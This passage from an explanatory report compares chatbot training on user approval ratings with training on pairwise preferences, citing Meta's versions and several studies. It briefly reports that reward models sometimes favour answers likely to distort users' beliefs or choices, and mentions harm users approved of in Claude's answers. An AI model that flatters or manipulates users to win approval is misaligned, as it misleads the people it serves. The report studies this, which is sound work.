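None of these companies reports training a second version of its product on comparisons or categories from the same users. Meta's version with no weight on hearts was trained on preferences, but they came from expert annotators, who saw different conversations and followed guidelines. Its better helpfulness score is also partly to be expected, because the helpfulness model that scored it was trained on data from the same kind of annotators and was also used to train all three versions.

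Some evidence suggests that training a reward model on preferences doesn't reliably prevent the kind of harm that users approved of in Claude's answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes favoured answers with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices. The test used artificial prompts, while the thumbs data came from real conversations, so the results can't be used to rank the two kinds of feedback.

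Han and colleagues compared training on single labels with training on pairs, using Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if it had been preferred and 0 if it had been rejected. The resulting reward model was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. As with KTO, however, both sets of labels came from the same comparisons, so the test measured the effect of discarding the pairing, not the effect of asking people to approve or reject single answers.

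Meta could have tested what its chatbot would have learned from comparisons by showing a random group of users two answers at a time and training a fourth version on their choices. It could then have judged all four versions on measures defined without using hearts or those choices, such as whether factual answers were correct.
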